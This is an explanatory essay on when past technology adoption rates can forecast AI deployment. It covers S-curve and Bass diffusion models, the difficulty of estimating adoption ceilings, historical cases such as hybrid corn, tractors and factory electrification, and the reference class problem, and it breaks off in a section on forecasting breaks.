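# When past rates of technology adoption can be trusted to forecast AI deployment

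## What is a base rate of technology adoption, and how is it turned into a forecast?

A base rate is a measure of how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. For example, electricity took decades to change the way factories worked, and anyone who therefore expects artificial intelligence to take decades to change work is arguing from a base rate.

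In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use electricity, computers and the internet as the reference class for AI. All three are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions. In each case, the cycle of building products, spreading them and learning from their use took several decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we should expect the same to happen with AI as well". The Substack writer oliviahelens disputes this reference class in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that a gradual arrival would not make AI continuous with older technologies.

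Even with the right reference class, a past rate reflects the prices, rules, adopters and infrastructure of its time, which together make up a regime. A break is a change of regime after which the old pattern no longer predicts adoption. So a forecaster needs to know the old rate, what it measured and what produced it.

### What the rate measures

Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. AI forecasters need "deployment" to mean regular use in real work or daily life, rather than building or demonstrating a system.

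Adoption is one step in a longer sequence. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using the products, and later the economy produces more as a result. In slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an AI example of each of the first three steps: large language models are the invention, a code editor with AI built in is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with such tools are early adopters. The economic effect usually comes only after complementary investment, meaning the other changes needed for a technology to raise output, such as changes to buildings, skills, workflows and law.

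Each step takes a different length of time, and people often quote the time for one step as if it applied to another. The best-known figure for electricity is an example. The economic historian Paul David, whom the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites, found that the gains from electric power showed up in productivity figures almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. That figure measures the delay in economic effect, and factories were already buying electric machines during part of it. It is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take to reach most offices, though it may be a fair guide to how long offices will take to get much out of it.

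Another measure is the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) used two centuries of data and found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries converged, while long-run penetration rates, the extent of use once a technology had arrived, diverged. Arrival dates alone would therefore have suggested that the gap between these countries was closing.

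The traditional measure of diffusion is the number of adopters divided by the number of potential adopters. It captures the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, which economists call the extensive margin, but not how much they use it, which is the intensive margin. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) points out that a company counts as an adopter whether one worker has the technology or all of them do. The paper uses credit cards as an example of a fuller measure. Card transactions per person equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder, and either factor can grow while the other stays constant.

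The two measures give very different impressions of AI adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most of them used it infrequently, and the same study put its share of work hours at between 0.5% and 3.5%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a forecaster has to choose one measure before applying a past rate of adoption.

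### The logistic curve

Diffusion typically follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then levelling off at a ceiling. The usual formula for it is the logistic,

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0))),

where A(t) is the level of adoption at time t. K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. It need not be 100%, since some people or firms may never want the technology. The speed is r. While adoption is still far below the ceiling, it grows by a constant proportion each year, and r sets that proportion. The midpoint t0 is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling; growth in absolute terms is fastest at that date and slows afterwards.

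If s is the share of the ceiling reached by time t, the formula can be rearranged as t = t0 + ln(s / (1 − s)) / r. The ratio s / (1 − s) is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes ln(81) / r, or about 4.39 / r. At a speed of r = 0.44 a year, that is about ten years. This duration does not depend on the ceiling, so two technologies can both take ten years even if one ends up with a fifth of firms and the other with nearly all of them.

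Researchers have fitted curves of this shape to the adoption of hybrid corn in American states, the antibiotic tetracycline among physicians in four American cities, and 22 manufacturing processes and machines in Britain. Comin and Mestieri report that the fit is generally good, and they list several quite different explanations for the shape. In epidemic models, people adopt a technology after hearing about it from someone who already has it, so news spreads slowly while there are few users. In other models, everyone is well informed but costs and profits differ between firms, so firms adopt one after another as the technology becomes worthwhile for them. Early users may also make a technology respectable, or lead others to copy them without much independent thought.

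Having several possible explanations makes forecasting harder, because a good fit does not show which mechanism set the speed of adoption. If people adopted slowly because they didn't know about the technology, faster communication should raise r. But if cost held them back, r depends on how prices change, and better communication would make little difference.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which underlies much of the later practice of forecasting new-product sales, separates two reasons for buying. Some people adopt at a constant rate p, regardless of what others do. Others imitate, at a rate equal to a coefficient q multiplied by F, the share of the market that has already adopted. In each period, a fraction p + qF of the people who have not yet adopted do so. *The Bass Model*, a textbook note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn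 (2007), gives the example of room temperature controls, with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a market of 16 million units. In the first year, 10% of the market buys, or 1.6 million units. In the second year, the fraction rises to 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.141, and 14.1% of the remaining 14.4 million is about 2 million. If q is larger than p, yearly sales rise to a peak and then fall, and total adoption follows an S-curve. If p is larger, sales are highest at launch, as with a blockbuster film. When p is zero, the Bass curve is the logistic curve, with q as its growth rate. Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well.

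### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

An S-curve is easy to fit once adoption is complete, but a forecaster usually has only the beginning, which contains very little information about the end. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace this difficulty to the logistic equation. Each year, adoption A grows by r × A × (1 − A/K), where r sets the speed and K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to one, so growth is close to r × A whatever the ceiling is. Early observations are therefore enough to estimate r but not K.

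Two technologies can spread at the same speed but differ in how many firms eventually adopt them and when. In a made-up example, both have a speed of r = 0.44, but one has a ceiling of 30% of firms and reaches its midpoint in year 6, while the other has a ceiling of 90% and reaches its midpoint in year 8.5.

| Year | Adoption with a 30% ceiling | Adoption with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
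| 1 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 25.6% | 59.3% |
| 15 | 29.4% | 85.1% |

Up to year 2, the curves differ by at most half a percentage point, too little for a survey with an ordinary margin of error to detect. By year 10, one technology has more than twice as many users as the other.

This example understates the difficulty of forecasting because it assumes that both curves are logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves in which growth is exactly exponential until adoption reaches half the ceiling. Within that family, even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from the early period could not distinguish one ceiling from another. Real populations may behave similarly. If the enthusiasts who adopt first differ from the majority in what they want and whom they listen to, data on the enthusiasts give no information about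 where adoption by the majority will stop.

The errors also tend to be in one direction. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found that when the Bass model is fitted without knowing the ceiling, the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, as if diffusion were nearly over regardless of when the data end. As they added more data for twelve innovations, each 10% rise in observed adoption went with, on average, a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated ceiling and a fall of 10% in the estimated strength of imitation.

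The same drift appeared in simulated data that the Bass model itself had generated, so it can occur even when the model is correct. Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute it to having too little data for the number of quantities being estimated. They found that in conditions typical of marketing, the method can put the ceiling 20% too low and the strength of imitation 30% too high, which makes diffusion look faster and smaller than it will be. When they tried a more flexible model on six innovations, the estimates shifted even more.

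*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) qualifies the result by showing that the direction of the drift depends on how skewed the diffusion curve is, so the estimated ceiling is often too low, but not always. Sandberg and colleagues report a similar tendency in logistic fits, which place the midpoint near the present and therefore the ceiling at about twice the current level. They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets resistance early.

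Oil is their usual example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert fitted a bell-shaped curve, the yearly counterpart of an S-curve, and forecast that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. For decades afterwards, forecasters kept predicting an imminent world peak while output rose, even though they had plenty of data and few people doubted that the oil in the ground was finite.

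*Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of road transport policy, notes that when one technology replaces another, an analyst needs data from beyond the midpoint of the transition even to determine how long it takes. But if the analyst waits for that data, *Beyond S-curves* (2022) observes, most of the development has already happened and the forecast is of little use.

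### Three ways to use a past rate

The simplest way to use a base rate is to treat it as a duration and assume that AI will take about as long to get from one point to another as an earlier technology did. Comin and Mestieri describe a measure of this kind for countries, the usage lag, which is how many years ago the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain's lag in personal computers in 2002 was 13 years.

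A duration needs no data on AI, which makes it attractive early on, but it is very sensitive to the adoption level at which measurement starts. On the logistic curve with r = 0.44, adoption takes five and a half years to rise from 1% to 10% of the ceiling and another ten to reach 90%, so the same technology can be said to take ten years or fifteen. Selection is another problem. Lilien and colleagues warn that records of past diffusion mostly describe innovations that succeeded, and that a forecast drawn from them will be too favourable unless it allows for the chance of failure. That chance may be small by now for AI as a whole, but it is not small for a particular AI product.

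Another approach is to extrapolate a curve. The forecaster fits a logistic or Bass curve to the figures on AI so far, or borrows the values of p and q from a similar product when there are no figures yet. This makes use of AI's own record, but the ceiling is still a problem. Lilien and colleagues recommend setting it from outside evidence, such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions, and using the data to determine only the speed. The basic Bass model also keeps the ceiling fixed, which is hard to defend for a technology that gains new abilities every few months. Lilien and colleagues mention versions in which the ceiling changes with prices, uncertainty about performance and the size of the target group.

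The past rate can also serve as a prior, a starting estimate with a stated range of uncertainty, which the forecaster revises as evidence on AI comes in. Sandberg and colleagues tested how much it helps to know a logistic curve's speed beforehand. In each of 500 trials, they drew five noisy points from before the midpoint of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, then estimated the ceiling. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the speed also had to be estimated and 1.04 when it was already known. Knowing the speed cut the bias by more than half, but the standard deviation of the estimates rose from 0.14 to 0.19, so any single forecast remained uncertain.

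Nobody knows the speed of AI adoption in advance, whereas Sandberg and colleagues knew the speed in their case. Electricity, computers and the internet form a reference class of only three, which can support only a wide prior. A few years of good data on AI should therefore change a forecast of its speed a lot but hardly change a forecast of its ceiling.

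## How long did earlier technologies take, and why?

In the largest historical datasets, a technology took a little over 40 years on average to get from its invention to a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated an average adoption lag of 45 years. Comin and Mestieri estimated 42 years, using 25 technologies and 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), later added electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. It reports an average of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The three averages are close, but the studies share much of their data and method, so they don't independently confirm each other.

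In all of these studies, the researchers infer when a technology arrived in a country from how its use changed each year, measured in units such as tonnes of steel or numbers of telephones. Use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly later, so a country whose growth is slowing sharply probably started recently. If the records begin too late to show the slowdown, the method gives no usable date. Fink and colleagues dropped estimates that were statistically imprecise or that put adoption more than ten years before the invention, which left 57% of their country-technology pairs.

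### The spread around the average

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years | Standard deviation across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 117 | 61 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 21 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 22 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 10 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 1 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 2 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 4 |
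| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 2 |

In Fink and colleagues' estimates, the lags have a standard deviation of 35 years, nearly as large as their average. A tenth of the lags are 7 years or less, and another tenth are 81 years or more. On their own, differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation, and differences between countries account for 28%. A forecaster's choice of comparison technology therefore matters about twice as much as the choice of country.

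The year of invention is partly a matter of judgement. The WIPO dataset dates the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the roads before 1900. Counting from 1900 would add more than seventy years to the lag, even though the cars spread no differently.

All three studies find that newer technologies arrive sooner. In the WIPO data, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, or by two thirds over a century. Part of this trend may be an artefact, because a technology invented in 1990 cannot show a lag of 50 years in records that end in 2023. Fink and colleagues report a much steeper decline of 5.7% a year for technologies invented after 1990. But the only such technologies in their data are the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and just 12 of the estimates come from advanced economies. Solar power took longer to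 arrive than electricity had, despite the overall trend.

The spread of a technology within a country after it arrives is usually measured by the time adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Long delays in this spread led Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) to re-examine the farm tractor in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. The earlier estimates they cite include an average of 15 years for a group of 21 innovations and a range of 15 to 30 years for most of a group of 265. On the logistic curve, 15 years corresponds to a speed of r = 0.29 a year, and 30 years to r = 0.15. Individual cases fall well outside this range. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and hybrid corn took between 4 and 12, depending on the region.

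### Depth of use does not follow the logistic curve

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. It finds that diffusion no longer follows a logistic curve once the measure includes how much each adopter uses a technology.

The reason is that depth of use has no obvious ceiling. A household can connect to the electricity grid only once, but it can go on buying appliances for decades. For measures of this kind, Comin and Mestieri use a curve of a different form, which in simplified notation is

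log(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T),

where t is the date and T is the date at which the technology arrived in the country. The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens, which produces the fast early growth. The term b·t is a steady trend that continues indefinitely. The constant a moves the whole curve up or down and captures how intensively a country uses the technology. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the ceiling K of the logistic curve. Someone who fits a logistic curve to kilowatt-hours, or to hours of use, will therefore tend to forecast a plateau that never comes.

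Adoption lags in rich and poor countries converged, but Comin and Mestieri found that countries outside the West used technologies on average only 47% as intensively as Western countries. They also found that the gap was wider for recent inventions than for old ones. Comin and colleagues had earlier found countries converging by about 4% a year within a typical technology. Both results can hold because the gap can narrow as each technology matures and still be larger for each new technology than for the one before.

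The evidence that digital technology has begun to reverse the divergence in depth is thin. Fink and colleagues suggest that it has, and estimate that developing economies use 4G networks 35% more intensively than advanced ones. But for mobile networks they count the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not those people use it, which is closer to a measure of breadth. For the internet, they estimate that developing economies are at about 44% of the advanced level.

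### What the data leave out

Technologies that failed do not appear in these averages. Comin and Mestieri started with a database of 104 technologies and kept the 25 with broad coverage in rich and poor countries and records going back to the early phase of diffusion. They assumed that these 25 were representative of everything invented in the period. A technology that never spread widely could not have met the first condition, so supersonic passenger travel, the picture telephones of the 1960s, and many forgotten inventions are missing.

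The average of about 40 years therefore applies only to technologies that eventually reached much of the world. It also mostly reflects poorer countries, since advanced economies make up only 23% of the pairs in the WIPO data. National totals cannot show which firms adopted first or what held the others back, so evidence on causes has to come from studies of single technologies.

### Finding out whether it pays: hybrid corn

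American farmers began planting hybrid corn, a cross of selected inbred lines, commercially in the early 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to its spread in each state and crop-reporting district. This reduced the differences between places to three numbers: when the spread began, how fast it went and the level at which it stopped. Griliches (1960) explained all three mainly by profit in a shorter account, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*.

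Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. For most of that time, southern farmers had no suitable seed to buy, so the delay doesn't show that they were slow to accept the idea. A hybrid suits a particular climate and length of growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn, where they expected to sell the most seed.

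Once good seed was on sale, the speed of adoption depended on how much a farmer stood to gain. Hybrids yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, which meant an extra 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land that produced 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that produced 20. Almost all farmers tested hybrids on part of their land first, and because yields vary from season to season, a large gain shows up in a trial sooner than a small one. Adoption was fastest in Iowa and the surrounding area and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta.

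The ceiling on adoption also depended on profit. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had levelled off at 30 to 60%, because the seed did not pay for itself on poor land without irrigation. Griliches expected such ceilings to move if better hybrids appeared or the market for corn improved.

Sociologists had used education, status and personality to explain who adopted early. Griliches tested whether an index of living standards explained differences between states and found that it did not. He conceded that poor land and poor farmers usually went together, which made their effects hard to separate. His best evidence against the living-standards explanation was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow even though the farmers were not especially poor.

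### Waiting for a better or cheaper version: tractors

Griliches later named the rising relative yields and falling price of hybrid corn as major reasons farmers switched to it. This explanation differs from slow learning, because if a technology keeps improving, some people are right to reject it at first and adopt it only once it is worth having.

American farmers took roughly half a century to replace horses with tractors. They had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. The price of a typical tractor, adjusted for inflation, was about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far more of them in the later period. Several economists concluded that farmers in the 1920s had been too slow to buy tractors. One estimate was that for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

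Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether farmers who maximised profit would have adopted tractors at the same pace as real farmers. In their model, farmers have all the information they need and can rent any machine, so ignorance and lack of credit cannot delay them. Using actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, they calculated how many tractors such farmers would have used. The result closely tracks the real S-curve.

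Wages and tractor quality explain how long tractors took to replace horses. Horses needed a lot of labour, so they were a reasonable choice while labour was cheap. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, an improvement that is not visible in the price of an average tractor. If wages are held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and the shortfall is much larger if quality is held at its 1910 level instead. Expecting improvement can itself delay adoption, because buyers know that next year's better or cheaper model will reduce the value of this year's.

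The test is less demanding than the close fit suggests. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the number of tractors, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those dates is a real prediction. They also adjusted farm productivity so that the model matched actual total output. Still, the model shows that an S-curve can appear without any slow spread of information. In that case, past adoption does not itself drive further adoption, and an extrapolation that assumed a normal S-curve would have been wrong if wages had stayed low after 1940.

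Adoption time also depends on the range of jobs a technology can do. Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, points out that early tractors were useful for only a few field operations and crops. They spread rapidly within those uses, but overall adoption stayed limited until manufacturers developed more versatile machines. National adoption can therefore be slow even when a technology spreads quickly within each use, because adoption starts at different times for different uses.

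### Rebuilding around the technology: electric motors in factories

Unlike farmers, who could plant hybrid seed in the same fields as before, factory owners had to rebuild much of the factory to get the full benefit of electric motors. This is the best-known case of a technology delayed by the need for complementary investment, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes it in detail.

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows underneath. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. Because of this system, factories were built on several floors around the engine, according to an article on the History News Network.

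Electrification went through several stages:

- **1882 to 1885.** Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. Most motors had less than one horsepower until 1885, when Frank Sprague introduced reliable larger ones.
- **Late 1880s and 1890s.** Factories replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Electricity was cheaper than steam for small users, but large plants could still get power more cheaply from their own steam engines.
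- **From the mid-1890s.** Some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This cut friction losses and meant that one group could stop while the others ran.
- **The 1920s.** Factories began to adopt "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor, according to the Substack essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Owners no longer had to arrange machines along a shaft and could place them in the order that suited the work.

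In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. David (1990) estimates that it took roughly another two decades for their share to reach half, and Devine reports that it was about 78% by 1929.

A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor counted as an adopter immediately, but saved little beyond some fuel and trouble. The larger gains came from reorganising production, and engineers first had to work out how to design a factory for electricity.

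### The productivity J-curve

While firms make these complementary investments, their measured productivity can stagnate or fall, and then rise sharply. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. It arises because statistics count the hours people spend redesigning work but mostly do not count the new design as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It buys a new technology and assigns 10 of them to reorganise production for three years. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the firm is building something valuable. In the fourth year, all 100 return to production and make 120 units with the new methods, so measured productivity rises by a third. The statistics understate the firm's productivity during the reorganisation because they don't count the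 30 worker-years spent on it as an investment. They then overstate it because part of the extra output is a return on that uncounted investment.

American manufacturing after 1879 looks at first like a national J-curve. With 1879 set at 100, output per unit of capital fell to 49 in 1919, then rose to 75 in 1929 and 114 in 1948. Output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% afterwards.

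The details fit the theory less well. Devine gives a value of 70 for 1899, so about three fifths of the fall had already happened when motors supplied less than 5% of factory power, and something else must have caused most of it. Output per hour kept growing over the period, though slowly. Its faster growth in the 1920s is better evidence for the theory, since it came just as factories were changing their layout. Output rose by 64% during the decade while total hours of work fell.

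There are also reasons not to treat electricity as a template. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David (1989) warned that his comparison between electricity and computers had many limitations if taken very literally. He also described the shift from one technological regime to the next as path-dependent, meaning that it depends on accidents and earlier choices. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, argues that other episodes deserve equal weight. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies, and the boom that information technology produced in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early.

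The J-curve also makes early productivity figures hard to interpret. One would expect weak productivity if firms were investing in a large later gain, but also if the technology were not much use. To tell the difference, a forecaster needs separate evidence that firms are reorganising their work.

### Replacing equipment that still works

Old factories remain in place even after it is widely known how to build better ones. David attributed the slow electrification of factories largely to the fact that replacing plants that were still serviceable was unprofitable.

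Two factory owners with the same information can sensibly choose different technologies if one of them already has a working plant. That owner has already paid for the plant, so they compare the cost of running it with the full cost of a new one. Suppose a steam plant costs 100 a year to run, and an electric one would cost 70 a year to run plus 50 a year to pay off. The electric plant would cost 120 in total, so the owner keeps the steam plant. Someone building a new factory has to buy a plant either way. If a new steam plant costs 40 a year to pay off, steam would cost 140 in total, so the electric plant is the better choice.

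If all owners wait until their equipment wears out, its lifetime determines how fast a new technology spreads. If machines last 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, one thirtieth of them need replacing each year, and the new technology takes 24 years to go from 10% to 90% of the stock, however good it is. Adoption is faster in a growing industry, because new capacity doesn't have to replace old equipment. In American manufacturing, the total power driving machinery roughly tripled between 1899 and 1919, by Devine's figures. New installations alone could have raised the electric share to half without anyone scrapping a working steam engine. In a stagnant industry, owners would have had to replace nearly half of their existing capacity to reach the same share.

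Old equipment sometimes lasts far longer than average. Some older plants kept turning their shafts with a single electric motor until the 1960s.

### Network effects

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. The first telephone subscriber had nobody to call, and each new subscriber gave everyone else one more person to call. Their adoption can therefore stall below a certain level and speed up above it.

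In the simplest model of network adoption, the value of joining is v multiplied by F, where v is the value of a connection when everyone has joined and F is the share of the population already connected. If joining costs c, it is worthwhile only when F is greater than c / v. For example, if v is 100 and c is 20, joining is worthwhile only once more than 20% of the population is connected. Halving the cost lowers this threshold to 10%. Below the threshold, the network depends on enthusiasts, subsidies, or groups such as firms and their suppliers who agree to join together.

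Fink and colleagues estimate that the telephone took an average of 51 years to reach a country and the mobile phone took 14. One likely reason is that the first mobile phone owners could call everyone who already had a landline. But mobile operators also did not have to run a wire to every house, and the cross-country data cannot show how much of the difference is due to each factor.

Network effects are also hard to detect in an adoption curve. In the Bass model, both network effects and word of mouth raise q, the coefficient of imitation. A forecaster who borrows a high q from a messaging service may therefore be assuming a network effect for a product that has none.

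### Institutions

Laws, public bodies and organised interests can delay the adoption of an otherwise profitable technology, or speed it up. Griliches found that the Southeast got hybrid corn seed later than the size of its market would suggest. The region's public experiment stations produced few important hybrids before the mid-1940s, and private seed companies faced obstacles there. Minnesota and Wisconsin got their seed relatively early because their stations had begun research long before and did more of it than expected for the states' corn acreage.

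Prices and institutions together shaped the adoption of nuclear power in the United States. Reactor technology was available in the 1950s, but nuclear power supplied less than 4% of the country's electricity in 1971. Oil prices then rose sharply, and the share grew to 11% by 1980 and about 20% by 1990, where it stayed. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the halt to cheaper oil and to the cost of dealing with radioactive waste. The waste was piling up at the plants because the country had no permanent place to store it, a problem that better reactors would not have solved.

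It is hard to say how much institutions matter in general. Comin and colleagues found that the same countries tend to rank high or low across many technologies, so something about a country as a whole affects its adoption. That could be its institutions, its income or its schools. Comin and Mestieri represent barriers to a particular technology as a tax on it, which can stand for missing roads, scarce credit or interest groups that use politics to restrict a rival. They deliberately leave open which of these matters most.

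### Causes of delay compared

Several of these causes usually act on the same technology, and the effect of removing one depends on the others. Removing a delay shortens the total by its full length if the delays follow one another, but if they run at the same time, the total is only as long as the longest delay. For example, better advertising of hybrid corn in Alabama in 1936 would not have sped up adoption, because there was no suitable seed to buy.

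| Cause of delay | What governs its length | What would shorten or lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether it pays | The size of the gain compared with ordinary variation in results, and the cost of a trial | Shorter if gains are large and trials cheap; longer if benefits are small or hard to measure |
| Adapting it to local needs | How many different versions users need, and what suppliers expect to earn from each | Shorter if one version suits many uses or public research fills gaps; longer in small or unusual markets |
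| Waiting for a better or cheaper version | The pace of improvement, and the cost of the old method, including wages | Shorter if quality or wages rise or prices fall; longer if the old method gets cheaper or buyers expect a much better version soon |
| Complementary investment | How much of the buildings, skills and workflows must change, and how long it takes to find a design that works | Shorter if the technology fits existing work or firms can copy a proven design; longer if each firm must work out its own |
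| Replacing long-lived equipment | The remaining life and running costs of the old equipment, and the growth of the industry | Shorter if the industry is growing or old equipment becomes expensive to run; longer if it is durable and cheap to run |
| Network effects | The share of people who must join before joining pays for others | Shorter if the technology works with an existing network or early users get subsidies; longer if rival standards split the users |
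| Institutions | The time needed to change rules, build public facilities or overcome opposition | Shorter with public research or supportive rules; longer if organised interests resist or a necessary public facility is missing |

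## What must stay the same for a past rate to carry over?

A past rate of adoption carries over to AI if the causes that produced it still act on similar adopters with similar strength. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have each worked out part of this condition. The first question is which past cases to count.

### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, which can have different rates. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Smith's chance of benefiting is then 10% if we class him as English and 90% if we class him as a person with tuberculosis.

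The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who had gone to Madeira, if there were enough of them. The advice is less useful for AI, because each detail added to the class removes past cases, until AI is the only technology left in it.

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem arises however one defines probability. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating probability as a degree of belief does not remove the problem, because one still has to decide which facts should constrain the belief. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, people who make many predictions at once can use statistics to reduce the problem. But it concludes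 that statistics alone cannot solve the problem for an individual case, and the spread of AI as a whole is an individual case.

Three possible classes for AI give very different forecasts. The last class is agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

| Class | What AI shares with it | What it suggests | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Most of the economy can use it, and the largest gains require reorganised work | Decades, as with electric motors in factories | Most office uses of AI need no new building or machinery |
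| Smartphone apps | It reaches people through devices they already own, and a trial costs little | Months or a few years for a popular product to reach most of its users | Installing an app rarely requires a firm to change how it works |
| Hired labour | An agent can take instructions and do a task within an existing workflow | Weeks or months to fill a position, with the total set by how much work is worth paying for | A firm can hold an employee responsible for mistakes |

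These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the app comparison is mainly about how soon people will try AI and the electricity comparison is about how soon they will gain much from it. They still conflict about, for example, the share of office work that AI will do in ten years. To choose between them, a forecaster has to know why the gains from electricity came slowly and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

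### Rates that come from people's choices

Adoption rates result from many decisions, and people decide differently when their circumstances change. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used this point to criticise the forecasting of his time. Economists were predicting the effects of new policies with equations fitted to past spending, investment and prices. Lucas pointed out that these equations summarised what people had chosen to do under the old policies, so a new policy could change the equations themselves. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

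One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimate of its effect assumed that firms expected the credit to be permanent. If they expect it to end, they have a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that when a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one came into force, it would increase investment by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. For a credit that came and went every other year, the increase would be about seven times the estimate. He assumed that firms adjust their equipment within a year and acknowledged that slower adjustment would probably reduce these ratios.

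Farmers who expected better tractors had a reason to wait before buying. A firm that pays for AI by the month can switch when a better model appears, so it has less reason to wait even if it expects rapid improvement. A forecaster who applied the farmers' delay to AI would be assuming that firms still have to buy and keep the product.

Lucas thought that the economic models of the time predicted the next few quarters well, because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors and behaviour usually changed slowly. But he thought this success was no evidence that the same models could predict the long-run effects of a new policy. Some changes, such as a tax that everyone knows is temporary, also have an immediate effect.

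The Lucas critique gives no general estimate of how large the effect of a change will be. Keynesian economists who tested it against the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s argued that other factors were the main explanation. Similarly, even if AI buyers face new conditions, those conditions may have little effect on how quickly they adopt it.

### Shifts in the average

Some changes damage forecasts much more than others. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) reviews research on economic forecasts that turned out much worse than their past record suggested. It identifies the main cause as a location shift, a change in the average around which the data vary.

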